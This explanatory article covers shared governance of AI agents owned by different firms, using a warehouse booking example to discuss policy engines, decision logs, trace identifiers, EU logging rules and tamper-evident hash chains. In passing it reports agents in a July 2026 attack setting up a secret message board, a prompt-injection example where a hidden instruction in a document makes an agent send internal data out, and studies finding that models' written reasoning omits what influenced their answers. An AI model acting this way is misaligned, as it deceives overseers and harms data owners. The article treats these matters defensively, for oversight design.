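# Governing AI agents with different owners in one system: decision logs, shared constraints and rule changes

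## Why agents with different owners need shared governance

Shared governance of AI agents means the rules, records and technical checks that bind agents working in one system for different people or organisations. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task. It might query a database, draft a contract, send an email and then decide from the reply what to do next. In present-day agents, a language model makes these choices while the task is running. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) concludes that the same agent may therefore take a different route each time it does the same task, so there is no single behaviour to inspect and approve beforehand.

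An agent's owner is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is accountable for it. Someone has to be accountable because agents are not legal entities, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out. Agents share a system when what one does can change what another does or knows, so two agents that only read and write the same file share a system even if they never exchange messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system in roughly this way.

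Suppose three firms store goods in one warehouse. Firm A makes paint, firm B makes cleaning solvents, and firm C makes perfume. Each has an agent that books pallet spaces through the warehouse's booking service. The warehouse has constraints, which are explicit statements of what agents may, must or must not do. The constraints in force together form its rule set, which has a version number. Version 1 allows at most 10 pallets of flammable goods across all three firms, and version 2 will lower the limit to 8. Even if the agents never communicate, each pallet of A's paint reduces the number of flammable pallets that B and C can store.

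### What several owners change

If one company owned all three agents, it could manage the limit internally. It could tell each agent how many pallets it may book, read all three logs, and update all three agents at the same time. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. They distinguish it from federated governance, where several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and from open environments, where no central authority exists. The warehouse is a federated case. So are two departments of one business with diverging interests, since an "organisation" in their sense can be as small as a team. A firm can also leave singular governance without noticing. For example, if a customer sends an agent to a help desk built for human customers, the system then includes an agent with a different owner.

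With three owners, the agents have no common manager. Firm A can reconfigure its own agent or switch it off, but it cannot do either to B's. It also cannot take back a commitment once another firm has acted on it. Reid and colleagues note that recourse then depends on cooperation, contract or law, all of which move at human speed. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects the wider economy to be similar, with a few platforms governing their own agents tightly and nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms. This is a forecast from an essay, but it describes the warehouse well enough if A and B both claim the last space.

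The organisations also lack a common view of events. Each keeps its own logs and monitoring, which stay separate unless someone builds a way to combine them. Suppose A's log shows 4 flammable pallets, B's shows 4 and C's shows 3. Each log is accurate and each firm is far below the limit of 10, but the building holds 11. Kaptein and colleagues describe a subtler case inside a bank, where an advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. Neither agent breaks a rule by itself. The bank can at least compare the two agents' histories, whereas separate firms would need an arrangement to do so.

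The owners' interests are also partly opposed. All three firms want to avoid a warehouse fire, but each also wants as many of the ten spaces as it can get. If only one firm holds back, the main effect is that the other two get more space. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models drew on a renewable resource such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. The firms have the same incentive to take as much as they can, though a simulated fishery is quite different from a logistics contract.

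There is also a little evidence from trades of real goods. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, relaying the Financial Times, describes a September experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which employees' agents traded books. Agents instructed to negotiate ruthlessly did slightly better, while more cooperative ones sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that everyone got one. Even a slight advantage can make an owner hesitate to have their agent cooperate. According to the article, Anthropic is now studying "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests.

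Finally, the owners release changes on separate schedules. Firm A may switch to a new language model on Monday, B may rewrite its agent's instructions on Thursday, and C may change nothing for a year. Nobody tests the resulting combination, because no firm can load the other two agents into its own test environment. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field named "deadline" that has different operational meanings on the two sides of an exchange. Each agent fills it in correctly by its own definition, and the error goes undetected. The rule set also changes on its own schedule, so version 2 may arrive while some agents are halfway through a task they began under version 1.

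Such systems are not yet very common. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that planned coordination between agents was rare even inside a single organisation. In several of their cross-company examples, the agents still deal with people at the other company. Pactum's agents, for instance, negotiate for Walmart with suppliers' staff. But contributors to open-source software already send coding agents into a common codebase, and rival retailers' pricing systems react to one another all day.

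The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* describes a chatroom where 14 agents belonging to different tech founders and investors met while their owners had dinner. The host set the rules (thirty minutes, no links, no sharing information without the owner's permission), but some agents still misunderstood the opening prompt. Having several owners adds difficulties, but having a single owner does not make agents safe. The same article recalls the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which the agents that set up a secret message board all belonged to OpenAI.

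Agents with different owners need shared rules that apply while they are operating, not only contracts between their owners. Rival firms have coordinated through contracts for centuries, but a contract that lets one firm sue another next spring does not stop an agent from bringing one pallet too many into a building tonight. Reid and colleagues give the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. Such flights are routine because an international body supplies a shared framework that both sides follow during the flight.

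### One action, from proposal to record

Most designs for keeping it out start from a principle that *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) states as "proposals are not effects". An agent may compute anything, for any length of time and from information of any age, but it may not put the result into effect by itself.

Suppose the warehouse holds 6 flammable pallets and firm A's agent wants to add a pallet of paint thinner. The agent first makes a proposal, which is a request that names the agent, the action and the details. The proposal doesn't yet change anything in the warehouse. In Salas's protocol, it also includes the task, the snapshot of facts and rules the agent worked from, the specific ones the request depends on, the model and tool versions used, and the supporting evidence.

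A policy engine, a component outside the agents, then checks the proposed action against the rule set and returns a decision. Here it adds 1 to 6 and returns "allow" because 7 is within the limit of 10. A different component, the enforcement point, applies the decision. Every governed action must pass through this point before it takes effect. In the warehouse, it is the booking service. The *Glossary* from NIST, the American standards institute, also defines the part that decides and the part that enforces separately. This separation lets people read and revise the rules without rewriting the booking software. It also leaves a weak spot, because a refusal has no effect if the booking service ignores it.

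The action then commits, meaning that it takes effect. The booking service writes the reservation and the count becomes 7. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) shows why check and commit should be treated as separate events. A team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits, and two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. The policy engine checks both requests against the figure of 9 and correctly allows both. Both transfers commit, and the team has spent 11. The same problem can occur with pallets in the warehouse. Peng and Wu use the term "stale authorization" for cases where the system acts on permission after the facts that justified it have changed.

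The last step is to write a decision record, a log entry that shows who proposed what, on which inputs, under which rule-set version, and with what result. Refused proposals get a record too. Putting this step last is a slight simplification, since some designs write a record before the action. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer around agents, forbids any external effect unless a decision record that permits it already exists, and that record includes an identifier for the policy version. Salas's service stores the verdict and the intended action beforehand, then adds a receipt once the outside system has carried out the action. The order matters because if the booking service writes the reservation first and crashes before it writes the log, the warehouse has a pallet with no matching log entry.

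All of this works only if agents cannot bypass the shared authority. Salas tested this with a small set of processes representing the authority, an outside service and a program that compared their records. When every action had to go through the authority, 18 authorised commands produced 18 effects. When some processes also held credentials for the outside service, 8 further effects occurred. The comparison program found all 8, but only after they had occurred, and only because the outside service kept a complete journal. The evidence is modest, since it comes from one independent author's local prototype running replayed proposals, but the problem does not depend on the exact numbers. If firm B's agent keeps an old password to the booking database, it can bypass the policy engine, so the limit will fail even if the engine is flawless.

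### Why the check has to stand outside the agents

Owners already have simpler controls, which differ in what they can prevent. An instruction in a prompt ("never exceed the flammables limit") makes a violation less likely but doesn't block one if the agent proposes it anyway. An access permission determines whether an agent can perform a kind of action at all, so firm A's agent either can or cannot book flammable pallets, however many the building already holds. A run-time check evaluates each proposed action against current conditions before it takes effect, and can also take earlier actions into account.

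This comparison comes largely from Kaptein and colleagues, whose paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The main point hardly needs any, because enforcing a limit on a running total requires knowing the total, and a permission based only on who is asking and the type of action doesn't take it into account. They add that a run-time check does little if the agent can skip it. Compliance is voluntary if the agent chooses whether to call the policy engine, and enforced if every action must pass through the engine before it can execute.

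Their policy engine, however, belongs to one organisation and monitors only that organisation's agents. If firm A installs one, it will detect A's mistakes but won't monitor B's bookings. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation without control over the environment in which an agent runs can only examine logs afterwards, and each firm in the warehouse is in that position with the other two firms' agents. The firms can address this by putting the enforcement point at the resource rather than beside each agent. All three agents have to go through the booking service, whatever model they run on and whoever wrote their instructions. The three firms then have to share the enforcement point and agree on what it does.

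Chan and colleagues call this kind of thing agent infrastructure, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols external to agents and meant to "mediate and influence their interactions with and impacts on their environments". They compare it to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which affect everyone on the road, whereas driver training works on the individual driver. The definition excludes what an agent needs just to run, such as its memory or rented computing power.

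The paper describes three functions of agent infrastructure. Attribution ties actions and other information to particular agents, their users or other parties. In the warehouse, it lets everyone establish whose agent booked the eleventh pallet. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with one another and their surroundings, such as through a common message format or a booking service that can refuse requests. Response means detecting harmful actions and remedying them, such as by reporting an incident or undoing a booking. The paper is an explicitly incomplete research agenda, so it describes what people might build but doesn't provide evidence that any of it works.

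These questions are older than language-model agents. Researchers on norm-governed multi-agent systems had long asked how to state obligations and prohibitions in a form that software agents could reason about. Many of those agents were programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) review this work in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, using a vaccination campaign as their example. A patient registered at a clinic in one country wants the injection in another. The two countries have their own health policies and may keep medical records in different formats, the eligibility rules change whenever a new variant appears, and the vaccination centre has to combine several policies and resolve the contradictions between them. The warehouse has the same kinds of problems. Kampik and colleagues also report that industry had barely begun to adopt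 the programming tools from this research, and that standards for communication between agents had received little recent attention. The field provides good questions and a vocabulary, but much less experience of running such systems between companies.

The three firms could therefore build many things together: a decision log they all trust, constraints against which every agent can be checked, a procedure for moving from version 1 to version 2 while bookings are under way, and a way to discover that A and B understand a booking differently. Each item costs money and requires competitors to agree. Chan and colleagues expect adoption to be harder between organisations than within one, and some parts, such as agent identifiers, are useful only if the other parties recognise them. Nobody will build everything for ten pallets, so the firms need to decide which shared parts are indispensable.

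## What a decision log must record

A shared log is the part the three firms could start on soonest, since keeping records doesn't require them to agree on any new limit. It is useful only if someone can answer questions from it long afterwards. Suppose an inspector counts 11 flammable pallets in the warehouse. The firms would need to know who owns the eleventh, whether anyone at that firm permitted the agent to book it, whether the limit that day was 10 or 8, and whether the booking service applied it correctly. They should choose the log's fields by working back from questions like these, because nobody can reliably fill in a missing field later.

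### One booking, field by field

The booking service might write the record below for firm A's pallet of paint thinner, the seventh flammable pallet in the building. The names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the log | 4127, at 14:02:31 on the booking service's clock | What had this service already done? |
| Agent and software version | "a-booking", release 3.2, as stated by the agent | Did the trouble begin with an update? |
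| Owner | Firm A, taken from its registered credential | Who answers for the booking? |
| Delegated authority | Delegation 88, from A's logistics manager: up to 2 flammable pallets a day, until 31 December | Had the owner permitted this? |
| Proposed action | Proposal A-2290, first attempt: store 1 pallet of paint thinner, 9 to 16 November | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| Inputs relied on | Flammable count of 6, read at position 4126; A's safety sheet for the product, version 5 | Were the facts right and current? |
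| Rule-set version | 1 | Which limit applied? |
| Decision and reason | Allow: 6 + 1 = 7, within the limit of 10 | Did the policy engine apply the rule correctly? |
| Actual effect | Reservation 5530 written, count now 7 | Did the booking take place? |
| Trace identifier | 7c1e…04b9 | Where are the matching entries in other logs? |

The log must record the agent's version as well as its name, because the name alone doesn't identify what ran. If firm A changes its language model on Monday and bookings start going wrong on Tuesday, the version number lets the firms find every booking the new version made. The booking service usually has to take the version on trust. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Under its *Overview* (2026), calling software may send its name and version with each request, but the field is optional and the protocol doesn't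 verify it. The specification advises against relying on it for security decisions. The record above therefore marks the version "as stated by the agent", but takes the owner from something the service has checked.

The log must record the authority each owner delegates to its agent, which is separate from the warehouse's rules. The warehouse allows 10 flammable pallets in total, and A's logistics manager allows A's agent 2 a day. If the agent books a third pallet while the warehouse total is below 10, it breaks A's limit but not the warehouse's. Without this field, A could later claim that the agent had no permission, and the warehouse would have no evidence to dispute it.

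The log should record the proposed action exactly as the service received it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that mediates what an agent may do inside a host application and keeps the model's proposals separate from the actions the host authorises. The paper lists "repudiation" among the threats, meaning that after a failure the host can't work out which tool call or decision caused it. The remedy is a structured log of events and a trace that the host can replay. The paper claims no formal safety guarantee, and the runtime covers only what passes through its own host, so Firm A would get a good record of its own agent and no record of Firm B's.

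A proposal also needs a number that stays the same when the agent tries again. According to the change list for the July 2026 version of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026), if the connection breaks while a reply is on its way, the client must resend the request under a new request number. But the booking service may already have recorded the first reservation. If the log holds only request numbers, one pallet booked twice by accident looks the same as two pallets booked on purpose. Logging the retry as "Proposal A-2290, second attempt" would distinguish the two cases.

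A decision log must record the inputs to an action because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on what led to it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that a user asks to summarise a supplier's document. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, reads a sensitive file, and then tries to send an email. The tool name, "send email", is the same as it would be for a harmless message. Only the email's provenance, which is the chain of earlier messages, data and actions behind it, shows that both an untrusted document and a sensitive file may have shaped it.

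In the warehouse, the booking service can check the count of 6 itself, but the safety sheet is stored on firm A's computers. The record can list the sheet's name and version instead of its contents, so that A doesn't have to show competitors what is in its paint thinner. This reference is useless if A later deletes the sheet, so A also has to promise to keep it.

Each entry should record the rule-set version, because booking a ninth pallet is allowed under version 1 but violates version 2. The reason should give the comparison that the policy engine made, with its numbers. A bare "allow" would force a reviewer to reconstruct the count. Refusals need the same detail. If firm C complains that the service refused its proposals while accepting firm A's, a reviewer can settle the complaint only by checking the refused proposals.

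The effect gets its own field because an allowed booking can still fail, for instance if the database is down. The service should be able to enter "unknown" there, so that somebody goes and counts the pallets instead of assuming the booking succeeded because it was allowed.

### Tying an action to an owner

The simplest way to fill in the owner field is to have each firm register its agents with the warehouse. The firm receives a credential, such as a secret key, which the booking service checks on every request. MCP has an authorisation framework for requests sent over the web. The July 2026 version of MCP forbids software from reusing a credential with any issuer other than the one that granted it, and it supports authorisation through a company's existing identity provider. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that identity provider support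 lets an IT department grant and revoke an agent's access as it would an employee's. This helps firm A control which systems its agents reach, but the warehouse still has to decide whether to recognise A's identity provider.

A credential proves that someone holding firm A's key made the request, but not that A's agent was working as A intended. If a malicious document hijacks the agent, the record still correctly names firm A, because A must stop the agent.

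A delegation record shows what the owner allowed. It must identify who granted the authority and to which agent, the actions and amounts covered, the expiry date, and whether the agent may pass the authority on. Suppose A's logistics manager authorises a planning agent to use 2 flammable spaces a day, and the planning agent hands the booking to a second agent. The second agent's authority can't exceed 2 spaces a day or outlast the first agent's. A reviewer should be able to trace any booking back through the chain of delegations to a person or an organisation. If the chain stops at an agent, part of the record is missing.

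Some early attempts send this information with each request. Kube Agentic Networking, a group working on agents within the Kubernetes project (software for running programs across many machines), proposes attaching the identifier of the user who delegated authority. The identifier shows who granted the authority but not the terms, so the "2 pallets a day" still has to be recorded elsewhere. Attaching it could also reveal the identity of A's employee to every company the request passes through.

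Neither method works on an agent that never registered. Suppose an unknown agent floods the warehouse's help desk with thousands of messages. The desk can see the messages but not who is behind them. The company that hosts the agent's language model (the vendor) has logs tied to a paying account, but can't tell which of its many sessions is sending the messages. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its own evaluation. The attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected.

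Their method bridges the split with a planted marker, which they call a canary:

1. The help desk, or an authority acting for it, puts a distinctive signal into content the agent will read, such as an unusual reference code in a reply.
2. It notes when the agent read the reply.
3. It asks vendors to search their logs for the signal, within a narrow window around that time.
4. A vendor with a match finds the session and the account, and can then warn or suspend the customer, or pass the information on through a legal process.

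The vendor runs the search internally, so the help desk never sees other customers' sessions. Ordinary owners don't have to register anywhere in advance.

When the owner wasn't trying to hide, the search worked nearly perfectly, finding every reference code that the researchers put into a conversation and that reached the model. Whether a code reaches the model depends mostly on where it is on the page. The clean-up that web agents perform before reading a page usually kept codes in visible text but removed codes in hidden parts more often.

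A determined owner can destroy an exact code by using a filter in front of the model to rewrite everything. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals based on meaning, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a style of speech. They planted five properties at a time, chosen secretly from a longer list. They counted a session as a match if a detector found at least three of the five for conversations, or at least four for web pages and hacking exercises.

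| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after general rephrasing | Found after rewriting aimed at the known list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The false-match rates in the second column deserve more attention than the percentages in the first. If a vendor had 1,000 unrelated web sessions open in the window, a rate of 10.6% would produce about 106 false matches alongside the one true match. Requiring all five properties cuts the rate to 2.0%, or about 20 sessions, but then the search finds only 86.3% of the marked pages. The researchers therefore treat the result as a ranked list for people to investigate, and it would be a bad idea to use it to suspend accounts automatically.

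The last column shows that someone who knows the list of possible properties can mostly escape in conversation. In a separate run with nine planted properties, though, the rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, which would hinder an agent trying to run a scam. An owner can also drop every message that looks like it might be marked, but at the strict settings the researchers chose, that meant throwing away 84% of ordinary conversations.

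Some of these figures may overstate how well the method works. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gives a detector more text to analyze, and the researchers ran no test with matched lengths. A model generated the conversations. The method also needs a cooperative vendor that keeps logs, so it doesn't work on an agent whose owner runs the model on their own machines. In the warehouse, the three firms can and should demand credentials, with this method as a fallback for unfamiliar agents.

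### Why sorting by the clock goes wrong

Once the owners are known, the obvious next step is to collect everyone's logs and sort them by time. Here are five entries from three logs.

| Event | What happened | Whose log | Time in that log |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A's agent sends its request for one space | Firm A | 10:00:05 |
| w1 | The booking service receives the request and books the space | Warehouse | 10:00:02 |
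| a2 | A's agent receives the confirmation | Firm A | 10:00:07 |
| b1 | B's agent sends its request for one space | Firm B | 10:00:01 |
| w2 | The booking service receives B's request and books the space | Warehouse | 10:00:04 |

A's clock is four seconds fast and B's is two seconds slow, so sorting the entries by timestamp puts them in the order b1, w1, w2, a1, a2. In that order, the warehouse appears to have booked A's space three seconds before A asked for it, which looks like fraud or a serious bug. B also seems to have asked first and been served second. Nobody could detect the clock errors from the timestamps alone.

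The firms should synchronise their clocks, which would remove most errors of this size. But agents can act many times within a second, and each owner controls its own clock. Even perfect timestamps only show the order of events, while a reviewer usually wants to know whether an earlier event could have affected a later one.

The happens-before relation is built for that question. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced it in 1978 for computers connected by a network, and Palumbo and colleagues adapt it to agents. One event happens before another if any of these holds:

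- The same agent or service produced both, in that order.
- The first is a message, and whoever produced the second had received it by then.
- The first is a call to a tool and the second is the tool's result, or something an agent did after seeing that result.

If x happens before y and y happens before z, then x also happens before z. Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other.

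In the example, a1 happens before w1, whatever the clocks show, because the service could not act on the request until it arrived. Likewise, w1 happens before a2, and b1 happens before w2. The service produced both w1 and w2, in that order, so w1 happens before w2. Therefore, a1 also happens before w2, although A and B never exchanged messages. This makes sense because A's booking raised the count that the service then checked for B.

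No path connects a1 and b1, so they are concurrent, and the logs can't show which firm asked first. If the firms want "first come, first served", they should define it by the order in which requests reach the booking service. That order exists in a single log and doesn't depend on anyone else's clock. The decision record includes a position number to capture it.

The happens-before relation includes everything that may have influenced an action, so if an agent reads a hundred documents before booking a pallet, all hundred count as possible influences, even though most are irrelevant. It also misses any contact that wasn't recorded. If A's manager phones B's manager to agree on a split of the spaces, the two agents' next requests will look concurrent even though they aren't independent.

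### Joining the logs with trace identifiers

To work out these paths, a reviewer has to know which entry in A's log belongs with which entry in the warehouse's. Engineers solve this with trace identifiers, and the usual format comes from the web standards body W3C. It contains a long number for the whole task and a shorter one for the step that made the current call. (It also has a version number and a flag, which comes up again below.)

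Suppose A's agent starts a task and gives it trace number 7c1e…04b9. Its first step calls the booking service and passes along the trace number and its own step number. The booking service logs both, gives its own work a new step number, and passes the trace number and the new step number to the system that assigns shelves. A reviewer can then collect every entry with that trace number from the three logs. Each entry identifies the step that called it, so the reviewer can link the entries into a tree without relying on clocks.

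B's booking belongs to a different task and has a different trace identifier. Only the shared count inside the booking service connects the two tasks, and neither trace shows the other. To find out why the service refused a pallet, a reviewer often has to look outside the trace, at the bookings just before the refusal in the service's own log. Records for a shared limit therefore need both trace identifiers, to link the steps of one task, and position numbers, to show the order in which the service handled bookings from different tasks.

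The main agent standards have begun to cover the first job. The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserves three field names for trace data. The fields are optional, but when present they must use the W3C formats. Several tools were already sending trace data this way, and the MCP proposal behind the change explains that common names were worth specifying because a trace breaks if one tool adds a prefix to a field's name. With the names fixed, a trace can follow a call from the host application through the server to whatever the server calls next, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

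The same version removed sessions, which had grouped a client's requests on the server under one ID. Anyone who used session IDs to reconstruct an agent's actions now needs trace IDs or IDs of their own.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. Version 1.0 is its first stable specification, according to Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. A June 2025 copy of the A2A guidance, which predates that version, recommended that both sides take part in tracing and pass the trace identifiers in web headers. A 2026 copy, Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, still recommends this rather than requiring it, and also advises logging on both sides. MCP puts the identifiers inside the message instead of the headers. When an agent receives a task through A2A and then calls a tool through MCP, its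 software therefore has to copy the identifiers from the headers into the message, or the trace tree splits in two.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, supplies the tools and common field names that both protocols point to. The names aren't universal yet, and Kube Agentic Networking mentions earlier schemes whose records need translating to match OpenTelemetry's. Engineers also designed tracing mainly for finding faults and slow services, and to save money they often keep only a sample of traces (a flag in the W3C format shows whether the caller recorded a given trace). Keeping one trace in ten is enough to spot a slow database, but it can't be relied on to preserve the record of a single event, such as the one involving the eleventh pallet.

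These standards leave out most of the decision record. MCP requires every request to carry a protocol version, and an article from the Agentic AI Foundation describes a similar header for A2A, where a missing header means the old version 0.3. Both give the version of the message format. MCP has no core field for the version of the rules, the terms of a delegation, or the reason for a decision.

MCP's Logging feature lets a server send diagnostic messages to a client. It still works, but the July version deprecates it in favour of OpenTelemetry or plain error output, and it may be removed in July 2027 at the earliest (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The firms would lose little, because it was never a decision log. Duraphe's complaint that MCP lacks built-in tracing and logging standards is fair for logging but slightly overstated for tracing, now that the field names are fixed.

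A small group can easily fill this gap. MCP allows anyone to add fields under their own prefix, so the warehouse could define one each for the rule-set version, the delegation and the proposal number, and have the booking service refuse requests that lack the delegation or the proposal number. The service would add the rule-set version from its own records when it replies. The three firms could agree on this quickly, but getting thousands of companies to use the same three fields would require a standard, and none exists yet.

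### The agent's own account of why

A component outside the agent observed or calculated everything in the record so far, except the few entries marked as the agent's claims. Language models also produce explanations. A's agent might write, "I booked one pallet because paint thinner stocks are running low." That sentence reads much better than "6 + 1 = 7", but it is the agent's claim, so it should not replace the calculation in the reason field.

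The sentence is evidence of what the model wrote, which may or may not describe what led to the booking. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so a reader of the reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

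Other tests give much lower rates of failure. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planting hints. It used pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and measured how often models consistently gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These figures don't contradict the first set, because a model can be consistent and still leave out an influence. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that when a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it.

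All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse, but the pattern still seems plausible for the warehouse. The agent's explanation will probably accurately reflect a long calculation about which pallets to move, but it can omit a simple influence that changed the decision, such as a line in a supplier's email urging the agent to book early.

The reason field should hold the policy engine's comparison, which anyone can repeat from the recorded inputs and rule-set version. The agent's explanation is also worth keeping, and can go in a separate field labelled as the agent's statement. If A's agent writes that it booked early "because reservations lapse after a day", and they actually last a week, that sentence is the quickest way to discover the misunderstanding. But the explanation shouldn't count as proof of what happened, or excuse a booking that broke the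 limit.

### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act set logging duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of certain regulated products.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to monitor the system after its sale, and to monitor its operation in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

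Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market under their name. They must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties apply only to logs that the provider or deployer controls.

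The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

An agent that books pallet spaces is probably not high-risk. Even if it were, the Act would meet only some of the firms' needs. Outside biometrics, Article 12 doesn't prescribe fields for the owner, the delegation or the rule-set version. Each company would keep its own logs, and these articles don't require those logs to be compatible. The most useful log, the booking service's, belongs to the warehouse, which may be neither the provider nor the deployer of A's agent, in which case nobody would have a duty to keep it. Six months is also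 short if a firm stores goods for a year and finds the damage when it collects them. The firms would do better to set the retention period in their own agreement, based on how long a dispute can take to arise.

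## Making logs credible to owners who do not trust each other

Even a log with all the right fields is of little use to firm B if whoever stores it can quietly change it. Suppose the warehouse company runs the booking service and stores its log. The company earns money on every pallet, and it has let in one flammable pallet too many. Before the inspector asks for the log, the company could mislead the three firms in four ways:

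- Alter an entry, for example by changing the owner of the eleventh pallet from firm C to firm A.
- Delete the entry.
- Keep two versions of the log, and show one to A and the other to B.
- Never record the booking at all.

Nobody can stop the company from changing a log on its own computers. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore aims for a tamper-evident log, in which other people can detect tampering. Altered and deleted entries are fairly easy to detect. Different versions of the log shown to different people are harder to detect, because those people have to compare what they saw. An event that nobody recorded is the hardest to detect, because the log contains nothing about it to check.

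### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system for detecting misbehaving computers in networks with several owners. Their formula is:

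hash of entry *k* = H(hash of entry *k* − 1, position, type, H(content))

If the company alters entry 4127, that entry's hash changes, which changes the hash of entry 4128, and so on up to the newest entry. Deleting entry 4127 also breaks the chain, because the hash of 4128 depends on it.

But the company could recalculate all the later hashes, which takes a computer moments. A hash chain is only useful if someone outside the company holds an earlier hash. The booking service should therefore sign the current position and hash after each booking and send them to the firm as a receipt. If firm A has a signed hash for position 4127 and the company later produces a chain that doesn't match, A can prove the contradiction to anyone. Because A can't forge the company's signature, the company can't claim that A invented the receipt, and A can't frame the company with a fake one.

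A receipt protects only the entries up to its own position. If the last receipt anyone holds is for position 4120, the company can rewrite everything after that without being caught.

Verifying a single old entry in a hash chain also takes a lot of data, because a firm needs every hash between that entry and the newest one. Crosby and Wallach calculate that verifying a random entry in a log of 80 million events would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB. A chain would be practical for three firms with a few hundred bookings a month, but not for a busy system of agents.

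### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree gives the same protection with much shorter proofs. Here is one for a log of eight entries:

```
                    1–8 (root)
                 /              \
             1–4                  5–8
           /     \              /     \
        1–2       3–4        5–6       7–8
       /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
      1     2   3     4    5     6   7     8
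```

The bottom row contains the hash of each entry. Each hash in the rows above is the hash of the two directly below it. The hash at the top, called the root, depends on all eight entries. The booking service signs the root and sends it to the firms.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To check entry 4, firm A hashes its own copy, and the service sends it the hashes for entry 3, entries 1–2 and entries 5–8. A combines the hashes for 3 and 4 to get 3–4, combines that with 1–2 to get 1–4, and combines that with 5–8 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, A can confirm that entry 4 in the log is identical to its copy without reading the other seven entries.

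Each level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 entries, so an inclusion proof for a log of a million takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A log of 100 million entries needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 KB per proof for a log of 80 million events, partly because it stored searchable labels beside each hash.

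A consistency proof shows that new entries were added to a log without changing the earlier ones. Suppose firm A kept the root from when the log had three entries. The log now has eight, and the service sends A the hashes for entries 3, 4, 1–2 and 5–8. A can rebuild the old root from the hashes for 1–2 and 3, and the new root from all four. Because both roots depend on the hashes for 1–2 and 3, the company running the service can't have altered or removed any of the first three entries. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an upper limit for the length of such a proof, which works out at 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for a million entries.

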